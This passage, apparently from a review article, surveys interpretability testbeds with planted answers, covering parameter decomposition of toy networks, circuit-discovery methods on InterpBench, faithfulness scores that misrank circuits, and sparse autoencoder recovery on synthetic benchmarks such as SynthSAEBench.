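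On the compressed-computation network, the method again found 100 pieces in the input matrix, one per function, which matched the original weights more closely than before. In the output matrix, it found 50 pieces that were active together. The researchers interpret these as one mechanism of rank 50 that writes all the neurons' results back at once. The attribution-based method had returned about 100 separate output pieces, which the earlier paper described as correct. The researchers now attribute that result to a badly chosen number of active pieces.

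The penalty on g still needs tuning. If it is too weak, one input activates many pieces in the input matrix. If it is too strong, the importance values fall well below 1 and the output matrix breaks up into roughly one piece per function, much like the answer they had just rejected. They note that too strong a penalty also worsens the reconstruction, so a user without the key would have some warning.

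The method found input mechanisms that crossed layers and one large output mechanism, both when the neurons were spread over two layers and when 51 neurons were spread over three layers, with 102 functions. The results varied with the random seed, and in the two-layer case the recovered pieces were consistently slightly too strong, which the researchers could not explain. The attribution-based method had struggled beyond two layers.

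### A transformer trained on induction

In all the networks so far, each input is a single list of numbers. Christensen and Smith extended the stochastic method to sequences in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025). The same word can matter in one position but not in another, so they added a small attention layer to the network that predicts importance.

The toy transformer has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs. It reads a sequence of random tokens in which a special token s appears once somewhere in the middle and again at the end. It must predict m, the token that followed the first s. In the first layer of the expected solution, the position of m attends to the s before it and records that it follows s. In the second layer, the final s attends to that position and copies m.

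In the first layer, the method found one piece in each of the query, key and value matrices. The query and key matrices together set where the head attends, and the value matrix affects what it copies. In the second layer, the method found one query piece, one key piece and 11 value pieces. Most pieces were active only where the two-step solution needs them, although the first layer's key piece was also active at 18% of unrelated positions.

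The 11 value pieces show that the key is incomplete. Christensen and Smith reason that one direction can't distinguish 128 tokens, so the value matrix must use several. But on average, only about five of the 11 pieces were active at once. That fits neither a single rank-11 mechanism, which would always be active as a whole, nor a separate mechanism for each token. The task determines the two steps but not how to divide the copying into mechanisms.

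The decomposed network's final predictions were almost identical to the original's, but its first-layer attention differed. The divergence between the two networks' attention patterns was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second, where 0 means identical. The decomposition therefore partly changed how the first step worked, even though the pieces still gave the right answers. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that establishing the ground truth is difficult even for transformers this small.

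### Adversarial decomposition

Random ablations can miss a harmful combination. Suppose 20 supposedly unneeded pieces change the output only when ten particular ones are more than half removed and the other ten are less than half removed. A random draw meets all 20 conditions about once in a million tries. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for harmful combinations by repeatedly adjusting the amounts removed in whichever direction raises the error, within the limits set by g. They train the pieces to keep the error low under the resulting ablations, and they keep the random ablations as a second loss.

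The method also adds two more losses. The rank-one pieces no longer have to add up exactly to the weights, so each matrix has a remainder Δ, which the method always treats as unneeded. The first loss keeps Δ small. The second penalises pieces that are active too often, because being rank one doesn't guarantee that a piece is simple.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain the need for the frequency penalty with a theoretical network in which 64 rank-one circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit runs at a time. Groups of eight share the same starting or target neurons, so the circuits in each group add up to another rank-one matrix. A method could return eight merged pieces or the correct 64 separate ones. Each input would need exactly one piece either way, so the importance penalty would not favour the correct answer. The frequency penalty multiplies each use of a piece by log₂(1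 + n), where n is the number of times the batch uses that piece. If a batch runs each circuit once, the penalty per input is 3.17 with merged pieces (n = 8) and 1 with separate pieces (n = 1).

They developed this version to decompose a language model. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) tested a closely related method on a toy model in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They explained only chosen inputs and let Δ absorb everything else. On the compressed-computation network, they targeted three of the 100 inputs and recovered exactly the three corresponding mechanisms in the input matrix. Training took about 500 steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full set.

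In the identity network, the choice of inputs changed how much of the mechanism the method recovered. When Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted one feature, they got one piece for the identity layer, which copied only that feature's direction. When they targeted three features, they recovered the whole rank-two matrix. So even when the method works as intended, a narrow dataset can make it recover only part of a shared mechanism.

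### Whether the objectives were fitted to the toys

The answer keys for these toy models are closely tied to the methods. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* says that mechanisms should be faithful, minimal and simple, then argues that the five single-column matrices are reasonable candidates for the true mechanisms because they have those properties. A method that optimises the same properties and returns those matrices has found the optimum of its own objective. This is a useful result, since the attribution-based method failed to find that optimum on the identity network, but it can't show that the objective picks out the right mechanisms.

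The output matrix of the compressed-computation network is a clearer case. The researchers changed their view of the correct answer after a new method returned a different one. Although they also cite theoretical predictions, and the new answer reconstructs the network more cleanly, an answer revised to fit a method's output can't independently test that method.

A simpler objection applies to the part of the key that didn't change. Any matrix can be split into its columns, so one could produce the planted answer for W without running a decomposition or even training the network. The shortcut is less obvious in the compressed-computation network, where each input has a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. But 100 such directions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so there are 100 reading directions that each pick out one input and are unaffected by the others. On the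 inputs the network receives, any input matrix can therefore be written as 100 rank-one pieces, one per input, whatever the neurons do with them. A critic made this argument in an online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. The critic thought the output matrix was the interesting part, and the method had returned that matrix as one undivided block.

The reply defended the undivided block. It argued that reading out each result separately would add a great deal of noise in a network that computes in superposition, so such a network should use one shared linear map, and a good method should report that map. But it agreed that the network tested was "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped", since it probably does not compute in superposition.

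Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since built the repaired version described earlier, partly to test these methods. They worked out by hand which neurons serve which function before anyone decomposed the network. Each neuron takes part in 10 to 12 functions, so a method that assigned whole neurons to functions would fail. They also found that the output matrix is close to a scaled inverse of the input matrix, with a cosine of 0.996. This leaves the old disagreement open, because one can describe such a matrix as a single map or as 100 readouts. As of July 2026, they had not run a decomposition on the network.

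Decomposition has already failed on a planted case that conflicts with its objective. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small transformer to copy a token, randomly switching off one of its two attention layers so that each learned to do the task alone. A correct decomposition would include both copies of this skill, but the objective rewards using as few pieces as possible, and one copy is enough to reproduce the output. The decomposition left many of the duplicate attention pieces in Δ, so deleting the pieces it returned could leave a working copy of the skill in the model.

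## Recovering planted circuits in compiled and semi-synthetic transformers

Most methods tested on planted circuits solve an easier problem than parameter decomposition does, because researchers supply examples of a named behaviour and the method only has to return the edges responsible for it. A good result therefore doesn't show that the method could list a network's mechanisms without a specified task.

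### How the methods choose edges

The methods compare a clean input with a corrupted one. They remove an edge by replacing its signal on the clean input with its signal on the corrupted input.

ACDC tests edges one at a time, working backwards from the network's output. It removes each edge and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, the edge stays out, and later tests run on the reduced network. This can miss backup edges, because when either of two edges is enough to preserve the output, ACDC can remove one without any effect and then has to keep the other.

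Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once:

estimated effect = (m′ − m) · ∇L

Here m and m′ are the edge's clean and corrupted signals, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the receiving component's input, measured on the clean run. EAP keeps the edges with the largest estimates. EAP is fast, but it assumes the loss changes linearly with the edge's signal. Suppose the loss is the output of a ReLU whose input is −1 on the clean run, and removing the edge raises that input to 2. The loss rises from 0 to 2, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

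The integrated-gradients form, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted states. In this example, the gradient is 0 over the first third of the path and 1 over the rest. The average is 2/3, and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct.

Edge pruning learns which edges to keep by giving each one a number that controls how much of the clean signal gets through. It trains these numbers to preserve the output while penalising each edge it keeps. Subnetwork probing does the same for whole components and also has an edge version. The comparisons below use subnetwork probing.

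### Which methods find the planted circuits

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023 and compared it with subnetwork probing on a few tasks, including some Tracr programs. According to Gupta and colleagues, the two methods did about equally well.

Gupta and colleagues found that, on the 16 main InterpBench networks, ACDC had significantly higher areas under the ROC curve than subnetwork probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004), subnetwork probing on edges (p ≈ 0.03) and EAP (p ≈ 0.00006). Its difference from EAP-IG was not significant (p ≈ 0.10). They also estimated the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score from another method. It was 0.91 against EAP, which came last, but only 0.54 against subnetwork probing on edges, so ACDC's lead over that method is very small. In one network, which checks whether each token has an odd or even length, every method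 except EAP beat ACDC.

ACDC and subnetwork probing performed about equally well in the early tests, but not on the SIIT models. One possible reason is that the SIIT models have very small gradients, and ACDC doesn't use gradients. But EAP-IG does use them and still did well, perhaps because it doesn't rely on the clean run alone. The early tests also included circuits that people had found by hand, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. In all but five cases, ACDC's ROC area for edges was at least as high on the Tracr version of a network as on the SIIT version.

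Tan and colleagues reran the five methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. The table gives precision and recall for circuits with no more edges than the planted one. The behaviour gap is the average distance from perfect faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better.

| Method | Median ROC area | Median precision | Median recall | Mean behaviour gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
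| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.138 |

EAP no longer ranks last, possibly because the two studies used different sets of networks. The ranking also depends on which points are used to draw the ROC curve. These areas under the curve use every available threshold, but when Tan and colleagues used ten fixed circuit sizes, as the MIB leaderboard does, EAP-IG had the highest median.

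The ROC areas make recovery look better than it was. Even the three best methods typically missed more than 40% of the planted edges when limited to the number of edges in the planted circuit. The median planted circuit contains only 5.7% of its network's edges. When EAP-IG kept 10% of all edges, its median recall was 100%, but its median precision was 29%.

Preserving the behaviour is also different from finding the planted edges. Subnetwork probing on edges had the second-smallest behaviour gap of the five methods, but its ROC area was well below that of EAP, which had the largest gap.

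InterpBench also has fewer independent tests than models. Tan and colleagues dropped 48 of its 86 models because, at the level of detail used for scoring, their circuits were identical to those of eight models they kept. An average over the whole collection would count a few simple circuits many times.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits, and many methods search for circuits that maximise it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether this score can favour the worse of two circuits of the same size. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks for which other researchers had published circuits in pretrained models. Three tasks use GPT-2 small: indirect object identification, choosing a later year, and completing an acronym. The fourth is completing Python documentation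 in a small attention-only model.

They gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness measured how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. To measure it, they replaced the signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts (resampling), with averages, or with zeros. Held-out behaviour measured how often the circuit's top answer matched the full model's on 100 different prompts, always with resampling. For the year task, they instead checked whether the circuit chose a later year. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with higher faithfulness has worse held-out behaviour.

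These scores can disagree even on a single prompt. For example, if the full model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a divergence of only 0.0008 but a different top answer. Another circuit that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 has the same top answer as the model but a divergence of 0.49. The first circuit scores better on faithfulness and the second on held-out behaviour. It isn't obvious which is the better account of the model, so a misranking doesn't always mean that the faithfulness score is wrong.

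Geng and colleagues studied the score without any discovery method by editing the known circuits, replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with ones from outside the circuit. With resampling, they found misranked pairs of edited circuits on all 14 tasks, at rates between 0.7% and 16.3%.

Some edited circuits also scored higher on faithfulness than the planted circuit, even though they matched the model's answers less often. With resampling, this happened in 50 of 1,769 comparisons on the InterpBench networks, and the match rate was typically about 0.1 percentage points lower. With zeros, it happened in 539 comparisons, and in 364 of those the match rate was at least five points lower. In a network that swaps neighbouring numbers in a list, 129 of 180 edited circuits scored higher than the planted one, although their match rate averaged 61 points lower.

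The testbed may partly explain the results with zeros, since SIIT lets spare components contribute constants and zeroing removes them. An edited circuit could score higher because it happens to include such a component.

Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task. From each run they took a circuit exactly the size of the known one, which gave 1,680 circuits. The table shows how often they found a misranked pair among circuits from the same method, using resampling for both scores.

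| Method | Pretrained-model tasks | InterpBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 8.4% |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 13.2% | 16.2% |

Most of these misrankings caused only a small loss in held-out score. On the pretrained-model tasks, the median loss was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of 959 misranked pairs lost five points or more. For most of these tasks, the held-out score is computed from 300 answers (100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals each), so 0.67 points is two answers. Another sample of prompts might well reverse the order of a pair that close. On InterpBench, the median loss was 0.11 points, and two of 1,310 pairs lost five points or more.

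The low rate for EAP-IG on InterpBench should also be interpreted with some caution. On every task, its circuits matched the full model at least 99.7% of the time on average, so many pairs were tied and few could be misranked.

Other replacements often made the problem worse. For EAP-IG on the pretrained-model tasks, the misranking rate rose from 24.4% with resampling to 46.2% with averages. For ACDC on InterpBench, it rose from 8.4% with resampling to 51.9% with zeros. Changing the formula for faithfulness helped little. With resampling, two scores based on the margin between correct and incorrect answers misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of all pretrained-model pairs, compared with 18.0% for the original score.

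### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute many misrankings to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals that a circuit normally receives from the rest of the network can change how its components behave. Suppose a component computes ReLU(s + c), where s comes from the circuit and varies between −2 and 2, and c comes from outside and is always 3. In the full network, s + c is always positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. If a researcher sets c to zero, the component outputs zero whenever s is negative. A circuit that doesn't depend on this component avoids the distortion and may score higher, even if it describes the network less accurately.

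To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs of discovered circuits, half from InterpBench and half from the pretrained models. The circuits in each pair differed in behaviour by at least 0.5 points and were misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored the full model's signals on some connections outside the circuits and recalculated faithfulness, leaving the circuits unchanged. They tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, from 80% down to 5% of the available groups of connections. A selection counted only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

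This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that arose with resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. At that level, the typical successful selection restored the inputs to a single component through 17 connections.

These results are good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking. But the search had up to 50 chances to correct each pair, so the figure of 96 would be more informative with a count of how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. Restored signals can also provide information that the circuit could not compute itself. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and present the procedure as a diagnosis rather than a better faithfulness score.

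### Behaviour is not the planted answer

The study evaluates circuits by their held-out behaviour, even on InterpBench, where the planted circuit is known. This does not measure how well a method recovers the planted circuit. No circuit could beat the planted one on a measure of recovery, but EAP-IG's circuits had better average held-out behaviour than the planted circuit on nine of the ten InterpBench tasks and tied with it on the other.

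Circuit size may be part of the reason. To run the planted circuits edge by edge, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of each planted component. In the largest case, this turned 30 listed edges into 587. A method that can choose 587 edges can include many useful ones that are not in the answer key.

Held-out agreement can also stay high when most of the planted circuit is missing. One network returns the last number in a list, followed by zeros. Circuits with 75% of the planted edges replaced still matched 90% of this network's answers, presumably because eight of its nine outputs are always zero. On most of the other networks, replacing the same share of edges reduced agreement to about 10% or less. The held-out test also replaces signals outside the circuit, so the distortion it is meant to reveal can affect its own results.

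The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% therefore show how often two behavioural measures disagree, not how often a method found the wrong mechanism. Geng and colleagues draw the same distinction. Their results are still a reason not to choose between similar circuits by faithfulness alone, and to check whether a conclusion holds under a different kind of replacement. When the circuit is planted, researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the recovered edges directly with the key.

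### Learning from known circuits

Planted circuits can also serve as training data. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a type of network whose nodes exchange information with their neighbours, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. For each edge, it takes the clean and corrupted signals and the gradients, combines them with information from connected edges, and returns a score. Unlike the other methods, it is trained on the known circuits of 25 networks. It then works on new networks without further training, but still needs prompts for a named task.

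Networks with matching programs, behaviour or circuits were grouped, and no group was split between training and testing, to avoid testing on circuits effectively seen in training. The 25 training networks formed only seven groups.

On 16 unseen networks, the method's median ROC area at the ten fixed sizes was 0.946, falling to 0.926 when information could not pass between edges. With all thresholds and newly selected settings, the median was 0.945, lower than the medians for ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP. When limited to the number of edges in the planted circuit, the method typically found 46% of the planted edges, compared with 30% when information could not pass between edges.

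So the graph network learned something that carried over to new circuits, including some in much larger networks. The largest test network had 1,520 edges, and the training networks had at most 262. But all of these networks come from RASP programs, Tracr's layout and SIIT training, and the graph network may have learned regularities of that process that aren't present in language models.

### Asking language models to explain the parts

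Finding a circuit does not explain what its components do. Khan and colleagues used their own labels for 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits to test whether language-model agents could explain the components' roles. They gave each agent the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. The agent examined one component at a time, proposing up to three hypotheses about its role and writing and running code to test them. At the end, it chose one of five role labels for each component and described what the component and the whole circuit did.

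| Model | Correct role labels | Description score | Correct task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. Human graders largely agreed with them on a sample. All four agents used models from spring 2026 or earlier, so agents with newer models would probably do better.

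The role labels are easier to guess than one would think from the percentages. The label is "mapper" for 72 components and "aggregator" for 32. Judging from the totals, all the MLPs appear to have one of three labels, and all the attention heads one of the other two. If so, an agent could label every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator, and get 64% right without running an experiment. Qwen's score is close to that, so the description scores are probably more informative than the label scores.

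An agent can also work out the task without looking inside the network. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without requiring it to follow their fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four of the other cases, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

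The stronger models failed mostly when they tried to test their hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests in a sample that human raters examined, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. Claude's code ran 93% of the time, although its tests were weaker. Removing the testing stage lowered Claude's accuracy from 79% to 73% on role labels and from 75% to 65% on tasks.

Khan and colleagues also tried three of the agents on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. They determined reference roles for its ten components by intervening on the model. Claude described eight correctly and two partly correctly, and GPT-5.4 six correctly and three partly correctly. Gemini got only one right and seven wrong, although it had the highest description score on the planted circuits. It often assumed that a component mattered because its activity was correlated with the answer, and that assumption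 is wrong for several components in this circuit.

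## Recovering planted features with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the most widely used unsupervised discovery method. Every feature in synthetic activations is planted, so researchers can check the directions an autoencoder returns against the full set of true ones. This tests the recovery of features rather than mechanisms, but it shows how well an unsupervised method performs when there are thousands of planted items to find.

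A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies an activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity that leaves only a few of its hidden units, called latents, above zero. The decoder has one direction per latent and sums the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. Training reduces the squared difference between this sum and the original vector. Designs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents low. The original uses a ReLU and penalises large latent values. TopK keeps the k largest latents on each sample, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across the batch, so some samples can use more than k. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Matryoshka autoencoders must also reconstruct the input from only the first part of their list of latents, which pushes common, general features to the front. All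 these objectives reward reconstruction and sparsity, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that recovering a particular structure is a separate goal.

### Good reconstruction without the planted features

Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on their 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, in two settings. In the easier setting, every feature had the same 0.625% probability of being active. In the harder one, the probabilities ranged from about 6% to about three in a million, which is closer to the long tail that researchers see in language models. The strengths of the active features had the same distribution in both settings.

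When all features were equally likely to be active, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to identify the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents in each sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

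When the features had unequal probabilities, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were frequent ones. The designs could miss so many features and still explain this much variance partly because the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%.

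TopK's advantage depends on the testbed. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per sample, and varied the number of features and how unequal their frequencies were. The table shows the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching when all features were equally frequent.

| Planted features | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
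| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Chance alone would give about 0.14 in the last row, so TopK did little better than chance with 16 features per dimension, although it had succeeded with 32 in the other test. Choi and colleagues think this sensitivity may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether sparse autoencoders work. They add that it is unclear which setting best resembles real activations.

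An autoencoder can learn the right directions and still get the activations wrong. In the easiest setting, the ReLU autoencoder's latents correlated at only 0.83 with the true feature strengths. When Choi and colleagues kept its directions but searched for the best latent values for each sample, the correlation rose to 0.98. The search didn't help when the directions were wrong. For TopK with 12,288 features, the correlation stayed at 0.02.

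*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of this kind of error, in which three features share two dimensions. Feature 1 has its own axis, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the last two mostly cancel, and the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). An encoder with exactly the right directions returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. No encoder could do better from this vector alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same vector. Cui and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model without biases or a sparsity penalty, full recovery is guaranteed if the features are so sparse that two are almost never active together. They find that it generally fails otherwise.

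Trained autoencoders may also fail in ways that theory doesn't predict. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) planted nested features, expecting autoencoders to recover them under some conditions and merge them under others. Across 165 combinations of settings, the autoencoders did neither. They reconstructed their inputs nearly perfectly, but the median best cosine similarity was between 0.5 and 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active.

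### SynthSAEBench

Korznikov and colleagues' features switch on independently of one another, but real features probably don't. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger testbed with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a child feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time. Weaker random correlations link features that aren't related in these ways. The features' frequencies follow a power law, and about 34 features are active on an average sample.

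On average, each feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.35 in the 100-dimensional test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would have a similar average to the 0.15 figure in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, which has around two billion parameters. By that standard, the features in the 100-dimensional test overlap far too much, even though the test's ratio of features to dimensions was meant to be realistic. Overlap depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features.

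The standard test uses autoencoders with only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. Its two recovery scores are the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, and the F1 score of each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature.

Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both scores despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Their highest F1 was about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so a linear method could detect most of what the autoencoders missed.

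Researchers had already seen both patterns in language models, where Matryoshka autoencoders do well on benchmarks despite poor reconstruction, and autoencoders in general are worse detectors than supervised classifiers. The testbed also reproduced three other known patterns: BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well; allowing more active latents raises recall but lowers precision; and Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do badly on benchmarks.

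A Matching Pursuit autoencoder has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation vector, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. To find out why this design performs poorly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. As the number decreased, the planted features overlapped more and the other designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching Pursuit's reconstructions improved, but both its recovery scores fell.

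This can happen because, with fewer dimensions, each step can remove a noticeable part of the remainder even if the chosen direction has nothing to do with the planted features. By a rough calculation, the best match for a random vector among 4,096 random directions accounts for about 5% of its squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoding procedures can easily overfit in this way. Later results point to a narrower problem. Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL, also replaces the encoder with a search on each sample. It looks for nonnegative latent values a that minimise

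½ · |x − Wa − b|² + λ · Σ a_i

where the columns of W are the learned directions and b is a bias. It then adjusts the sizes of the nonzero values without the penalty, and during training it discourages latents that are active together from pointing in similar directions. ConSDL recovered the directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeFOND, in which active latents repeatedly suppress others that overlap with them. It also corrects for the slow learning of rare features, whose directions ordinary gradient descent updates less often. On a version of SynthSAEBench with as many latents as features, BeFOND had the best recovery scores of the methods tested, including on the rarest quarter of the features. ConSDL and BeFOND may avoid Matching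 Pursuit's failure because they adjust all the latents together, whereas Matching Pursuit can't remove a latent after picking it.

### Whether language-model benchmarks track recovery

On language models, researchers have to use indirect benchmarks to compare autoencoders, and many of these benchmarks are collected in the SAEBench suite. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses SynthSAEBench to check three of them. The study covers 35 autoencoders (five designs at seven levels of sparsity) and tests whether those with better benchmark scores also have better recovery scores.

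Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept using only a few latents. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether classifiers for related concepts still work. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on data where two concepts always occur together, then removes the latents for the unwanted concept and checks whether the classifier stops relying on it. In the synthetic versions, the concepts are planted features or combinations of them, such as "features 17 and 1,098 are both active". The table shows rank correlations for features frequent enough that the autoencoders should have learned them.

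| Benchmark | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
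| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing was the most reliable of the three, but it misses some flaws in autoencoders. With 16 latents and single features, nearly every autoencoder was over 99% accurate, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The benchmark also does not test the decoder. Shuffling the decoder directions of an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B left its sparse probing score unchanged at 0.86.

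Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with MCC at its standard setting of 10 latents. When the concepts were features too rare for the autoencoders to be expected to learn, the correlation was 0.42, though a good benchmark should show none. On spurious correlation removal, 11 trained autoencoders scored better than the one built from the true features, although the benchmark looks acceptable at 10 latents. With 500 latents, better autoencoders tended to get worse scores.

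The study repeated the test on three variants of SynthSAEBench with different feature frequencies or strengths. The correlation between spurious correlation removal and MCC was 0.90 on one, 0.30 on another and −0.10 on the third. But each variant had only five trained autoencoders, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. These figures are too noisy to show how much the benchmark's validity depends on the data.

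Two other popular benchmarks could not be tested this way. Automated interpretability scores need text that a language model can describe. RAVEL needs a language model to intervene on, because it tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. On Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on automated interpretability and matched them on RAVEL, so a high score on either benchmark is not good evidence of recovery by itself.

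### Agreement on patterns and agreement on rankings

A builder who doesn't know a language model's true features can still compare the model with a testbed by checking whether methods behave similarly on both. Michaud and colleagues made such a comparison when they looked for the simulation settings whose cluster sizes best resembled those from a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from the five patterns that performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to language models.

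Reproducing the trade-off between precision and recall is weak evidence of realism, because allowing more latents to be active would raise recall and lower precision in almost any detection task. None of the five patterns was a prediction either, since researchers already knew about all of them.

Agreement on which method is best would be stronger evidence and matters more to someone choosing a method, but the results so far are mixed. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK came first and Matryoshka last, with mean best cosine similarities of 0.64 and 0.31 at 20 active latents. They used their own training settings and a score that lets several features share a latent, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had changed how Matryoshka autoencoders train to reduce the number of unused latents. These differences can change the rankings even on the same testbed.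 On Gemma-2-2B, partly random versions of TopK remained competitive with the fully trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of their simple setup.

BeFOND is a more encouraging case because this new method did well on both RAVEL and sparse probing. With about 524,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.827 on RAVEL, compared with 0.748 for the best standard design trained on the same amount of data. When the probe used a single latent, BeFOND's sparse probing accuracy was 0.789, compared with 0.774 for the best standard design. But both benchmarks are indirect, and BeFOND's larger lead is on RAVEL, which nobody has validated on synthetic features.

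For planted skills, the equivalent test would rank several discovery methods on a testbed and then on a language model. The methods that group examples have not yet been ranked on a shared testbed, because researchers tried each on a different task. Ranking them on a language model requires a score that works without an answer key, and the results for spurious correlation removal show that such a score can rank methods in the wrong order.

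## What carries over to pretrained language models

A result on planted skills can carry over to pretrained language models in three ways. The method may still run and give readable output. That output may be correct. The testbed's ranking of methods may also hold, so that the method that did best there is the best choice for a language model. Each needs its own evidence. Researchers have mostly shown that methods give readable output, which is the easiest of the three to show.

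### Methods that run and give readable output

Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on a Pythia model with 19 million non-embedding parameters, grouping 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters. They judged many of the clusters to be coherent, but they had chosen the tokens to suit the method. They kept only tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats (a probability above 90% for the correct token), partly because they reasoned that such tokens are more likely to depend on a single skill, as QDG assumes.

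They also left out tokens that completed a three-token sequence already seen in the text, since the model could predict these by copying. Such tokens were common, and QDG had trouble grouping them in early experiments. Copying from earlier text, often called induction, is one of the few skills that researchers already know language models have. These tokens could therefore have served as a small test of whether QDG finds a known skill, and QDG seems to have done badly on it.

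The remaining tokens contribute little to the model's average loss, which comes mostly from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits. The clusters therefore describe what the model does on text that it predicts well.

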